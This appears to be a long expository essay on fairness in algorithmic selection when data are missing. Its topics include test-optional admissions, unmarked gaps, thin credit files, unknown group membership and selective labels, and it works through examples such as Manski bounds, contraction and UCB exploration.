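The prediction in the table assumes that scores on the two tests have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, so an applicant 32 points above average on one test will be about 16 points above average on the other. Filling in the pool average is unfair to Q, and the next two treatments are unfair to P, who loses to R. To rank Q and R correctly against P, the college would need to know whether each missing score was above 68, the score at which their averages would equal P's.

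A score interval doesn't necessarily help. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15, the prediction of 76 is typically off by about 13 points, so the average of 84 is off by about 6.5. The resulting interval, 77.5 to 90.5, includes Q's true average, but R's true average of 61 is 23 points below the centre, more than three times the typical error of 6.5. The interval correctly describes the uncertainty when scores are missing at random, but R's score is not missing at random.

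The last row of the table avoids that assumption by using Manski bounds, which fill in the missing score first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. If the recorded score is right, the true averages of both Q and R must lie between 46 and 96. P's 80 is also in that interval, so the college can't rank P against either of them.

The width of the bounds equals the share of scores missing multiplied by the length of the scale, so they cover half the scale when one of two scores is missing and a tenth when one of ten is. Goldberg and colleagues suggest such bounds for grant reviews, as a possible input to their MERIT lottery, and note that more than 91 percent of reviewer-proposal pairs had a score in the Swiss foundation's process. With so few scores missing, bounds can separate many proposals. They are much less useful for an employer who relies on two pieces of evidence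 about each applicant and often lacks one of them.

Manski bounds also don't correct errors in the recorded scores. If awkward idioms lowered Q's score on the first test by 8 points, both ends of the interval are 4 points too low.

Finally, the bounds can reward an applicant for withholding a low score. If R had sent in the 30, the college would have ranked R below P. Because R withheld it, the poset approach would choose between the two at random if they were competing for one place. The college could prevent this by counting every missing score as zero, but Q would then drop to 46 through no fault of her own.

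### Test-optional admissions

Many US colleges faced this dilemma after they stopped requiring standardised tests such as the SAT during the Covid-19 pandemic. Under a test-optional policy, applicants decide whether the college sees their scores, so whether a score is missing depends on the score itself.

Imputation is harder when applicants can anticipate it. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a college treats every missing score as a 60. Everyone who scored below 60 gains by withholding, and the scores they withhold average 30. If the college learns this and treats missing scores as 30, only people below 30 gain by withholding, and their average is 15. The college has to keep lowering the value until withholding a score is as bad as reporting a 0. In practice, the process stops earlier because some applicants never took the test and others misjudge how a college will read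 their score.

Most applicants acted on these incentives. *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (2023) analysed applications to 50 major US colleges for entry in autumn 2021, using test scores that the colleges did not always see. Applicants withheld low scores and disclosed high ones. They also considered how selective each college was, what it said about tests, and how hard the pandemic had made it for local students to take one. According to Higher Ed Dive, enrolled students who had disclosed their scores matched the median of earlier classes at their college, while those who had withheld them averaged the 19th percentile. A college that replaced missing scores with its usual average would have greatly overestimated the scores of students who withheld them.

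A college that assumed the worst about everyone who withheld a score would make the opposite mistake and underrate some strong applicants. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) found that high-achieving applicants to Dartmouth College from less advantaged backgrounds too often withheld scores that would have helped them. Submitting raised their chance of admission from 2.9 to 10.2 percent. For high-achieving applicants whose parents had not attended college, it multiplied the chance by 2.4. Sacerdote and colleagues explain that elite colleges judge scores in light of an applicant's background, so a score below the college's average can still help the applicant.

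These applicants resemble Q more than R, although they themselves chose to withhold their scores. Those scores would have been useful, since Sacerdote and colleagues found that test scores predicted first-year grades equally well across income and other demographic groups, while school grades and class rank added little. This evidence comes from one highly selective college. Such applicants would have less reason to submit their scores to a college that ignored background when reading them.

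Scores are missing partly because some applicants know less about how admissions work. The EDU Ledger's *Test-Optional Policies Failed to Boost Underrepresented Student Applications to Elite Colleges* reports that first-generation students submitted scores less often at nearly every level of school grades. Whether a score is missing therefore depends on both the score itself and the advice the applicant received, and the college can observe neither.

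Test-optional policies have still helped some disadvantaged students. *Test-Optional College Admissions*, which used 2018 to 2021 data from the largest US application platform, found that elite colleges enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, particularly first-generation and lower-income students. Whether this made selection fairer depends on whether merit means what the test measures, and that can't be determined from the admissions data.

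Some colleges may also want less information about applicants. In *Test-Optional Admissions*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2025) propose that social pressure explains how a college could make better decisions with less information. In their model, a college is worse off when the public dislikes its admission decisions. If scores are missing, the public has less evidence to support an objection, so the college can admit more of the students it prefers. If so, the missing data are partly a result of the college's own policy, and a method that treats them as an accident of record-keeping is based on a wrong assumption.

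### Gaps that look like zeros

In all of these cases the college knows that a score is missing, but many databases don't mark their gaps. A government file that lists no psychiatric treatment may belong to someone who never had any or to someone who paid for it privately. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) studies records like these, where a missing entry is taken to mean that the event never happened and missing entries are more common in one group than in another.

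Suppose half of the analyst firm's applicants in each group hold a professional certificate, which adds 10 points to merit. The firm looks up certificates in a national register that lists every domestic holder but only half of the foreign ones. With 100 applicants in each group, the register lists 50 domestic and 25 foreign holders. The other 125 applicants appear to have no certificate, although 25 of the foreign ones do.

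A model trained on accurate records of performance will learn that unlisted people are on average 2 points better than people without a certificate, because 25 × 10 / 125 = 2. It therefore values a certificate at 8 points instead of 10, and its predictions are wrong for everyone who is unlisted:

| Applicant | True gain from certificate | Gain the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Listed holder, either group | 10 | 10 |
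| Unlisted foreign holder | 10 | 2 |
| Person without a certificate, either group | 0 | 2 |

The model's estimates average 6 points for domestic applicants and 4 for foreign applicants, but the true average is 5 for both. If the firm interviewed only people with a listed certificate, it would interview twice as many domestic applicants as foreign ones.

Akpinar and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models in which the two groups are equally good and one feature has unmarked gaps, meaning that some values are wrongly recorded as zero. The more often this happens, the less weight the model gives that feature and the more it gives to related features that are fully recorded. When an organisation selects a small share of people with the highest predictions, the group with more gaps is usually under-selected, because its predictions cluster more closely around the average.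 It can be over-selected only if the faulty feature and the others tend to offset each other strongly, which Akpinar and colleagues consider uncommon in practice.

They are mainly concerned with selections that people want to avoid. Child-protection agencies in the US use models to decide which families to investigate. Public records of health treatment are more complete for families on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The writer Virginia Eubanks criticised a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for targeting poor families by relying on data about people who use public services.

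Akpinar and colleagues tested the criticism with birth records from a US county. They trained a model to predict whether the authorities would remove a newborn from the family within three years. They then set the mental and behavioural health entries to zero for all mothers who were not on Medicaid, and retrained the model. In the range they examined, where the model flags at most a tenth of families, the retrained model flagged families on Medicaid about 10 percent more often than the original had. The true effect of unmarked gaps may be larger, because the original records probably already lacked many treatments covered by private insurance.

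They also added false zeros to public datasets, in up to 90 percent of one group's entries. In California census data, removing one group's entries for education or hours worked reduced that group's share of the people with the highest predicted incomes. The same thing happened with prior convictions in data from COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. In both datasets, the effect grew with the number of false zeros.

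The usual remedies for missing data work badly here because nobody knows which zeros are false:

- Dropping the faulty feature loses real information. In the birth records, it reversed the gap between insurance groups. It also increased the selection of Black families when the model flagged less than about 7 percent of all families.
- Treating every zero as a gap and imputing it gives invented convictions to people who had none. In the COMPAS data, this turned the under-selection of the affected group into over-selection.
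- Training only on people with non-zero entries recovers the correct weights, but the gap between groups grew. The model now gave full weight to a feature that was still falsely zero for many of the people it scored.

Akpinar and colleagues propose a method that corrects the weights and then replaces each zero with the average true value among people whose record shows zero. If m is the share of true values that reach the record, and gaps are unrelated to the true value, that average is

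average true value when the record shows zero = average recorded value × (1/m − 1) / share of records showing zero

For the firm's foreign applicants, m is 0.5, the average recorded value is 0.25 certificates and 75 percent of records show zero. The formula gives a third of a certificate, or 3.3 points. For domestic applicants, m is 1, so the formula gives zero. Both groups then average 5 points, as they should. But each of the 25 unlisted foreign holders still gets 3.3 points instead of 10, because the correction fixes the group's average without identifying which applicants hold unlisted certificates.

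It also requires m, which can't be determined from the register alone. A register that lists a quarter of foreign applicants might be missing half of the holders or none of them. Akpinar and colleagues suggest estimating m from outside data, such as private insurers' claims, or from patterns in the recorded data, which works only if the gaps within each group occur completely at random. Their method considerably reduced disparities in the COMPAS data with no visible loss of accuracy. But they had created the gaps in that data at random, so the test met an assumption that may not hold for real records.

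### Experiments on filling gaps

Missing data can do harm when a model learns from past records and when it scores a new applicant. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, isolated the learning stage. They used three standard datasets, covering 1,000 German credit applicants, 45,222 people in a US census file and 7,214 defendants in the COMPAS data. They created gaps at a rate of 50 percent under each of the three missing-data mechanisms, then either deleted the incomplete records or filled the gaps with the most common value, a value predicted from other variables, or a value borrowed from the most similar people. After training four types of model, they measured how selection rates and error rates differed between groups.

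Across 18 combinations of dataset, group and fairness measure, Bhatti and colleagues found that the mechanism behind the missing data made a statistically significant difference in 4, the method of handling missing values in 13, and the type of model in 16. Deleting incomplete records most often gave the smallest disparity, while filling gaps with the most common value or with values from similar people gave the largest. In the German data, fairer results tended to be less accurate, but they found no general trade-off in the other two datasets.

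Employers still need to consider why data are missing. Bhatti and colleagues tested every model on people whose records were complete, so they never scored anyone in the position of Q or R. And although a college can delete incomplete past records from its training data, it cannot fairly remove Q from the applicant pool.

Akpinar and colleagues showed with correctly weighted models that gaps at the scoring stage can be the harder problem to fix. Better training doesn't restore a fact missing from the record of the person under review.

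Other experiments that Bhatti and colleagues review had mixed results. In one, the fairness of predictions did depend on the mechanism, and imputation errors became more unequal between groups as more data went missing. In another, the best way to fill gaps varied with the type of model. An employer therefore cannot pick an imputation method from the literature and assume it will be fair in a new setting.

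### Thin credit files

Sometimes a person's whole history is missing. Lenders call a credit file "thin" if it covers few loans or few years, and people from poorer or minority backgrounds are more likely to have one. Blattner and Nelson (2021) examined the consequences in *How Costly is Noise?*, using credit records for 50 million anonymised US consumers. Their work also matters for hiring, since some employers use credit scores to screen applicants.

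The researchers measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, distinguished mortgage applicants who later defaulted from those who did not. For applicants who had been refused a mortgage, they used defaults on other debts, such as car loans. The chance that the score ranked a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter was 7 to 9 percent lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others.

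Blattner and Nelson found that correcting for a model's focus on the majority did little to narrow the difference between groups. They tried training separate models for each group and giving disadvantaged groups more influence in a shared model. About half of the difference came from the contents of the files, including how sparse they were, whether they recorded past defaults and how many types of loan they covered. The evidence suggested that the rest came from defaults that are inherently harder to predict, perhaps because some people's incomes are more exposed to recessions.

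To estimate the effect of noisier scores, Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending in which the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. Making the scores equally precise cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people to whom lending would have been efficient from the start. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that noise and default risk follow bell curves, but the researchers reached similar estimates of the difference in precision without the model.

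Thin files are in one respect the easiest kind of missing data for uncertainty-aware selection, because a lender can see that a file is thin and give the applicant a wider interval. This isn't possible for someone with a false zero. But the wider interval may still be centred in the wrong place. One person may have a thin file because she never wanted to borrow, and another because lenders kept refusing him. If the file doesn't record refusals, they look alike even if their risks of default are very different.

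The gap can also perpetuate itself. When lenders refuse applicants, those applicants cannot build the record that would make their next score more precise, which Blattner and Nelson call "credit score hysteresis". Wider intervals break this cycle only if they lead lenders to approve some of these applicants, because only a loan adds to the record.

### When group membership is missing

Several corrections described so far require the employer to know which group each applicant belongs to. At the analyst firm, a foreign applicant who scores 75 has an expected merit of 59, while a domestic applicant with the same score has an expected merit of 71 and an interval about half as wide. A wrong guess about nationality therefore moves the estimate by 12 points and gives the interval the wrong width.

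Employers often lack this information for legal reasons. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that EU data-protection law generally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Applicants could consent, but the law is unlikely to treat consent given to a prospective employer as free. The EU's AI Act allows the use of such data to detect bias while a system is being developed, but provides no explicit basis for using them once it is in operation. The researchers designed a protocol in which applicants give the data to an independent third party after they learn the outcome of their application. Because participation is voluntary, the resulting data may also be missing not at random.

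Some organisations guess missing demographic data, often from names and addresses. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tested how errors like those of five guessing methods affect a ranking algorithm that LinkedIn developed to represent groups in proportion to their numbers. The methods tended to classify members of minorities as White. In simulations and three case studies, such errors could leave the rankings much closer to the original unfair order than to the fair one. The correction also disadvantaged some groups that had not been disadvantaged before.

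When group membership has to be guessed, it helps to keep track of how uncertain each guess is. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) gives each person a probability of belonging to each group and limits the expected number from each group near the top of the ranking. In the paper's tests, this achieved fairness up to 2 to 10 percent higher than existing methods. The method's guarantees require that the probabilities are correct and that errors for different people are independent. A name-based method that systematically mistakes one minority for another group violates both conditions, and an employer can discover this only with some reliable data on group membership.

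Partial data may be enough for some purposes. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that recommend one of several fairness methods, and hid some or all of the group labels while the methods ran. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37.3 percent of comparisons. Ordinary variation changed it more often, in 53.8 percent, when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, which also changed the sample. However, the audit always had complete labels for measuring the results, so these findings don't offer reassurance to an employer who has no labels.

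An employer without any labels can still calculate bounds on the fairness of its decisions. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) combines an organisation's own records with public statistics that share a variable with them. A bank might know its customers' savings and occupations, while a census shows how occupation relates to ethnicity. Many joint patterns of savings, occupation and ethnicity fit both sources, and the method computes the fairness of the bank's decisions under each one. In 25,000 simulated cases, the resulting range always contained the true ratio of approval rates between the two groups. Averaging over all the patterns gave estimates that were right on average but typically missed the true ratio by around 0.4, where a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. The simulations used only three yes-or-no variables, and the computation grows rapidly with more.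 Even a narrow range would describe the applicant pool as a whole, so the employer could not use it to decide whose score interval to move or widen.

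## What is lost when outcomes are known only for the people selected?

Even an employer with complete files on every applicant has outcomes only for the people it selected. Researchers call such outcomes "selective labels". *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant.

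A firm finds out when someone it hired fails, but nothing in its records reveals when it rejected someone who would have succeeded. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the firm accepts 400, and 360 of them succeed. The firm can count its 40 wrong acceptances, but the number of wrong rejections could be anything from 0 to 600. If it had accepted everyone, the success rate could therefore have been anywhere from 36 to 96 percent.

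| Assumption about the 600 rejected | Successes in the whole pool | Share of capable applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All would have failed | 36% | 100% |
| Half would have succeeded | 66% | 55% |
| They resemble the accepted | 90% | 40% |
| All would have succeeded | 96% | 37.5% |

To accept the same share of capable people from each group, a firm needs the figures in the last column for every group, but it cannot get them from its records.

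Developers of hiring models often use assumptions in place of the missing outcomes. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes one common approach, which records everyone who was not interviewed as a failure, as in the first row. Another trains the model to predict whether a recruiter would interview the applicant, so the model learns the recruiter's mistakes.

The firm can learn more by accepting some people it would normally reject. If it draws 60 of the 600 at random and 30 succeed, the 95 percent interval for the success rate among the rejected runs from about 37 to 63 percent. The rejected make up 60 percent of the pool, so

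success rate of the pool = 0.36 + 0.6 × success rate among the rejected

and the range narrows to roughly 58 to 74 percent. The draw has to be random. If managers picked the 60 rejected applicants they liked best, the other 540 would probably do worse. The trial is also expensive, since 30 of the 60 recruits fail, compared with about 6 in 60 of the firm's usual recruits.

### Learning from the survivors

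Without such a trial, the firm trains its next model only on people its last model accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a decision-maker publishes a model, sees outcomes only for people who score above the threshold, and uses those outcomes to judge the next model. The paper calls training only on accepted people a "naive solution."

The cycle corrects overestimates of a group's success rate but can preserve underestimates. Suppose the firm keeps hiring from a group only while at least half of its recruits from that group have succeeded. In one group, 70 percent of applicants would succeed, but the firm has hired only four of them. There is an 8 percent chance that at most one of the four succeeds, in which case the firm stops hiring from the group and never sees the outcomes that would have changed its mind. If a group with a true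 success rate of 30 percent has a lucky start, the firm keeps hiring from it and soon discovers the error.

A fairness correction fitted only to the people selected can fail in the same way, as Kallus and Zhou showed in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018). Suppose, for example, that managers have held foreign applicants to a higher standard than domestic ones. The firm replaces the managers with a model and adjusts it to accept 90 percent of the successful past recruits in each group. Capable applicants whom the managers rejected tend to look weaker on paper, and the model accepts only a quarter of them.

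| | Domestic | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Capable applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Hired by the managers | 160 | 80 |
| Of those hired, accepted by the model | 144 (90%) | 72 (90%) |
| Rejected by the managers | 40 | 120 |
| Of those rejected, accepted by the model | 10 (25%) | 30 (25%) |
| Share of all capable applicants accepted | 77% | 51% |

The firm's records cover only the people its managers hired, and the model looks perfectly fair among them. In the full population, it accepts 77 percent of capable domestic applicants but 51 percent of capable foreign ones. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the remaining unfairness harms the same group as the original decisions did.

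### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Some organisations already have evidence about people they would usually reject, because their decision-makers disagree. Suppose the firm randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two managers. The strict manager accepts 400, of whom 360 succeed. The lenient manager accepts 600, of whom 450 succeed. Because assignment is random, the two pools differ only by chance, so both managers' results can be used to bound the same underlying success rate. The strict manager's results place it between 36 and 96 percent, and the lenient manager's place it between 45 and 85 percent. The second range is narrower because fewer outcomes are missing, and the firm didn't need to run a trial to get it.

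If the lenient manager would accept everyone the strict manager accepts, the firm can estimate the success rate among applicants on whom the two disagree. The lenient manager's 200 extra recruits brought 90 extra successes, so that rate is about 45 percent. The firm cannot use these figures to estimate the rate among the 400 whom both would reject.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, uses differences in leniency to compare a model with human decision-makers. The analyst starts with the 600 people the lenient manager accepted, all of whose outcomes are known, and removes those whom the model scores lowest until 400 remain. If 20 of the remaining 400 failed, compared with 40 of the strict manager's 400, the model has done better at the same acceptance rate. The analyst never has to guess how a rejected person would have performed, and the method works even if the managers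 relied on unrecorded impressions.

It does need comparable pools and at least one lenient decision-maker. The comparison also makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because the model was not tested on the 400 people whom the lenient manager had screened out. A model that would have accepted many of them might do much worse when used alone.

Kleinberg and colleagues applied the same idea to bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), where the near-random assignment of cases to judges makes strict and lenient judges comparable. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reviews this line of research and reports that it showed algorithms outperforming some judges at reducing reoffending. The 2023 paper calls contraction a heuristic and instead treats the choice of decision-maker as an instrument, which is something that affects who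 is selected but has no other connection with the outcome. This lets an analyst work out formally what the data can and cannot determine. Many employers could not use either approach, because a manager who specialises in one type of job or applicant does not see a random share of the pool.

Another proposal relies on agreement between decision-makers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. One reason is that these corrections usually give more weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected, and there may be no such people. Their alternative records a failure as the outcome for types of cases that experts consistently reject. This is reasonable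 if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice against foreign degrees, the method labels rejected applicants with those degrees as failures in the training data, even though their outcomes were never observed.

### What can be concluded without guessing

An analyst can still reach some firm conclusions without assuming anything about how rejected applicants would have done. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when outcomes are missing for everyone who was not selected. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group and fairness by the gap in selection rates. The analyst knows that gap exactly, because it depends only on who is selected, but can only put bounds on accuracy. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the firm was right about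 the 360 recruits who succeeded and about any of the 600 rejected applicants who would have failed. Anywhere from none to all of those 600 might have failed, so between 36 and 96 percent of the firm's decisions were right.

Even with bounds this wide, an analyst can compare two models under the same assumption about the missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues identify the assumption least favorable to any challenger, which is that the existing model would have been right about every person whose outcome is missing. A challenger that outperforms the existing model under this assumption also does so under all others.

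Suppose a firm's current model recommends rejecting everyone without a professional certificate, but managers sometimes overrule it. Of 200 applicants without a certificate, managers hired 120, and 110 of those succeeded. Even if all the other 80 would have failed, recommending rejection is right for only 90 of the 200, while recommending acceptance is right for 110. A new model that accepts these applicants is therefore more accurate, however the 80 would have performed. If it is more accurate for both groups and doesn't widen the gap in their selection rates, it is also at least as fair.

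The conclusion was possible only because managers had overruled the model so often. If they had hired 60 of the 200 and all 60 had succeeded, either model could still have been the better one, depending on the 140 missing outcomes. Liu and colleagues' result also requires that the records contain both successes and failures for practically every type of applicant. Because their fairness measure does not use outcomes, it does not address the harder problem of whether a model accepts equal shares of the capable people in each group.

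Stronger assumptions give exact answers. If outcomes are missing at random and every type of applicant had some chance of being selected, the analyst can reweight the people whose outcomes are known. For example, if a firm hired one in four applicants of some type, each recruit counts as four applicants. Liu and colleagues prove that any measure of accuracy or fairness is then identified. They warn that outcomes may not be missing at random when decision-makers use "soft information", such as interviews or documents that never reach the database. A manager who hires one in four applicants with the same record has probably noticed something about that person that the record doesn't show.

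Any evaluation of a new hiring model on old records lacks outcomes for the people who were not selected. D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for testing a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

### Choosing uncertain candidates in order to learn

An organisation can collect some of the missing outcomes instead of reasoning about them. Exploration means deliberately selecting people whose outcomes are uncertain under the model, to learn how they do. The random trial of 60 was a simple form of exploration, and more efficient forms focus on the applicants the firm can learn most from.

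Li and colleagues tested this on 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants on their résumés, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers compared the recruiters with two models, each of which estimated an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. One model simply chose the applicants with the highest estimates. The other used a method called Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), which adds a bonus for uncertainty:

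UCB score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the estimate

Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 20 percent with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has an estimate of 15 percent with an uncertainty of 6 points. Adding a bonus of 1.96 times the uncertainty gives them scores of 23.9 and 26.8, so the second applicant gets the interview. The uncertainty is larger for people whose characteristics are rare in the training data, and the bonus shrinks as outcomes for similar people are added. A wide interval therefore helps an applicant, whereas the cautious hiring committee that Salem and colleagues worried about would treat it as a risk.

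The researchers trained both models on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then had each model select from the 39,947 that arrived later. After every 100 applicants, they added new outcomes to each model's training data. Each model selected as many people as the recruiters had.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
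| Model choosing the highest estimates | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| UCB model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

About 13 percent of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. Compared with the recruiters' selections, the conventional model cut these applicants' share of interviews by more than half, while the UCB model more than doubled it. The UCB model's estimated hiring rate was 5 percentage points lower than the conventional model's, which Li and colleagues suggest may be due to exploration. A version of the UCB model without access to race, ethnicity or gender still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

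The two models' hiring rates are estimates because the study itself had selective labels. The models' selections did not lead to real interviews, so the researchers knew the outcome for an applicant a model selected only if a recruiter had interviewed that person. They dealt with this in three ways, each with its own assumption.

They began with the people the company had interviewed, so that every outcome was known. They used each method to pick the half of this group it rated higher, with a model of the recruiters' preferences in place of the recruiters themselves. The company had hired 17 percent of the people picked only by UCB and 6 percent of those picked only by the recruiters' model. This comparison could be unfair to recruiters if their real skill is screening out terrible applicants before the interview.

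The researchers then reweighted the known outcomes to represent all applicants, which produced the figures of 32 and 27 percent. The reweighting assumes that recruiters did not base their selections on anything missing from the data. Li and colleagues find that plausible, because recruiters never met the applicants and the company's software reduced most résumés to a standard set of fields.

Differences in leniency among recruiters provided a check on that assumption. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 percent more applicants than one at the 25th. The strict recruiters' interviewees were no more likely to be hired, as they should have been if recruiters could spot hidden quality. Among applicants who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter, those with high UCB scores were more likely to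 be hired than those with low scores, and also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

These checks make it fairly credible that the company was overlooking people it would have hired. The evidence on learning is weaker. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that selects 50 theatre graduates for interviews when recruiters had interviewed only 5. The model can learn only from those 5, and if they were unusually good, it will overestimate the rest. A live trial would avoid this problem and show whether the larger share of Black and Hispanic interviewees lasts as the bonuses fade and later selections depend on how well people do.

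Exploration costs more in lending, because a bank has to risk money to learn whether someone will repay. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) simulated a lender with 20,000 applicants arriving over a series of quarters. The simulation let them see whether refused applicants would have repaid and add several kinds of bias to the data.

They compared a lender that never explored with four alternatives. Three set aside a small share of each quarter's applicants for exploration and gave all of them loans. One drew this group at random from applicants who were neither clearly good nor clearly bad risks, and another favoured those more likely to repay. The third drew from applicants whose 95 percent intervals included the cutoff for a loan. The fourth alternative, counterfactual utility maximisation, did not explore but trained the model on the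 estimated value of refused loans as well as the actual profit on granted ones.

This last method produced the clearest gains in fairness in the main experiments, so those gains are not evidence for exploration. Lee and colleagues say it reduced profit little or not at all. But in the wider simulations in their appendix, it was consistently the least profitable method, and it ranked worst on fairness when a distorted measure replaced applicants' incomes. Exploration that favoured likely repayers was the most profitable in nearly every condition. Across all conditions, that method and the one based on intervals produced smaller and less variable gaps in selection rates than the lender that never explored, though no method was best in every condition.

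The simulation started with a quarter in which every applicant's outcome was known, an advantage real lenders rarely have. Lee and colleagues also point out that exploration could be unlawful in employment or essential financial services, since two people with the same record may get different decisions. Exploration also takes time to produce benefits. In an earlier simulation they cite, policies with random exploration did not overtake a fixed rule until the 50th round.

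### When the new outcomes are biased too

Exploration supplies missing outcomes but cannot correct errors in how an organisation records them. Suppose that 50 of the 60 people in the random trial succeed, but their supervisors record 20 of the successes as failures. The firm sees the same 30 successes as before and calculates the same range of 58 to 74 percent. If the outcomes of its original 400 recruits are accurate, the true figure for the pool is about 86 percent. A larger trial would make the firm more confident in the wrong figure. If it accepted all 600 and supervisors made errors at the same rate, it would record a success rate of 66 percent with no sampling error.

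Simulations by Lee and colleagues support the same conclusion. As they increased the bias in recorded repayments, the methods that explored performed about as well as the lender that did not explore.

Li and colleagues measure quality by whether the company hired the person, and they accept that this depends on managers who may be biased. They therefore present their results as a test of whether a model can improve the company's decisions by the company's own standards. They had performance ratings and promotions for only a small number of recruits.

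In the UCB example, the second applicant won an interview with an estimated chance of 15 percent and an uncertainty of 6 points. Suppose that 25 percent of people like her deserve to be hired, but biased interviewers approve only 15 percent. After enough interviews, the estimate is still 15 percent but the uncertainty has fallen to 2 points, so her score drops from 26.8 to 18.9. That is below the other applicant's score of 23.9, so the model stops choosing people like the second applicant.

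## Can wider intervals or a lottery correct errors that the data hide?

Ana and Ben apply for the same job. Ana's merit is 74, but every rater marks her down by 5 points. Ben's merit is 71, and the raters judge him correctly on average. Each rating also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points.

The employer averages n ratings for each candidate, which reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 5/√n. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 times that amount on either side of the average. If each candidate has four ratings and the averages equal their expected values of 69 for Ana and 71 for Ben, Ana's interval runs from 64.1 to 73.9 and Ben's from 66.1 to 75.9. These overlap, so the poset approach leaves the pair unranked. With 100 ratings each, the intervals are 68.02 to 69.98 and 70.02 to 71.98. They no longer overlap, so the method ranks Ben above Ana,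 although Ana is the better candidate.

Statisticians call the chance that an interval contains the true value its coverage. If b is the size of the hidden error and σ is the standard deviation of the random error in one rating, then

coverage = Φ(1.96 − b√n/σ) − Φ(−1.96 − b√n/σ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. Without a hidden error, coverage is 95 percent for any number of ratings. With one, it falls towards zero as ratings accumulate, because the interval shrinks around the wrong value. The table gives the coverage of Ana's interval and her chance of getting the job under three rules. For the random draws, it assumes that the employer has no evidence about merit except the ratings.

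| Ratings each | Ana's interval contains her merit | Ana wins: highest average | Ana wins: random draws | Ana wins: intervals, with a coin toss if they overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 39% | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 48% | 29% | 34% | 49% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 8% | 16% | 46% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.2% | 2% | 24% |
| 400 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

With only four ratings, the interval method gives Ana a 49 percent chance of being chosen, compared with 29 percent if the employer picks the highest average. The MERIT lottery does the same here, since it also tosses a coin when two intervals overlap. But this protection comes from random error, which is unrelated to the 5 points she loses, so a conscientious employer who collects more ratings removes the protection. With 100 ratings, her chance under the interval method falls to 24 percent, whereas it would have risen to 96 percent if the raters had judged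 her correctly.

A candidate whose merit really was 69 would get the same ratings as Ana. Any rule that uses only the ratings must therefore give both the same chance against Ben. The employer could guarantee Ana a 50 percent chance by ignoring the ratings and tossing a coin, but then a candidate with a merit of 40 would also get a 50 percent chance.

### Random draws and the doubts an employer writes down

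Thompson sampling does worse for Ana than the coin toss because it relies more on the ratings. Singh and colleagues accept that a biased merit distribution produces unfair rankings, and they want the employer to correct the bias openly in that distribution.

The distribution can include uncertainty that more data cannot remove. Suppose the employer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that raters deduct 5 points from everyone in Ana's group, and a 50 percent chance that they deduct nothing. After thousands of ratings, Ana's average settles at 69 and the other candidate's at 71. Ana's merit is then equally likely to be 74 or 69, so Thompson sampling ranks her first half of the time, however many more ratings arrive. If the employer thought the chance of a deduction was 5 percent, Thompson sampling would rank her first 5 percent of the time.

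An auditor can see which figure the employer chose and ask why. But the ratings are compatible with any figure from 0 to 100 percent, so the auditor needs other evidence to judge whether 50 percent is better than 5.

A lottery has a further problem when a whole group may share the penalty, because each random draw then raises either every member of the group by 5 points or none of them. Over many rounds of hiring, the group gets the right chances given the employer's beliefs, but in any single round the adjustment may be wrong for the whole group.

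### A common factor cancels in Equal-Opportunity Ranking

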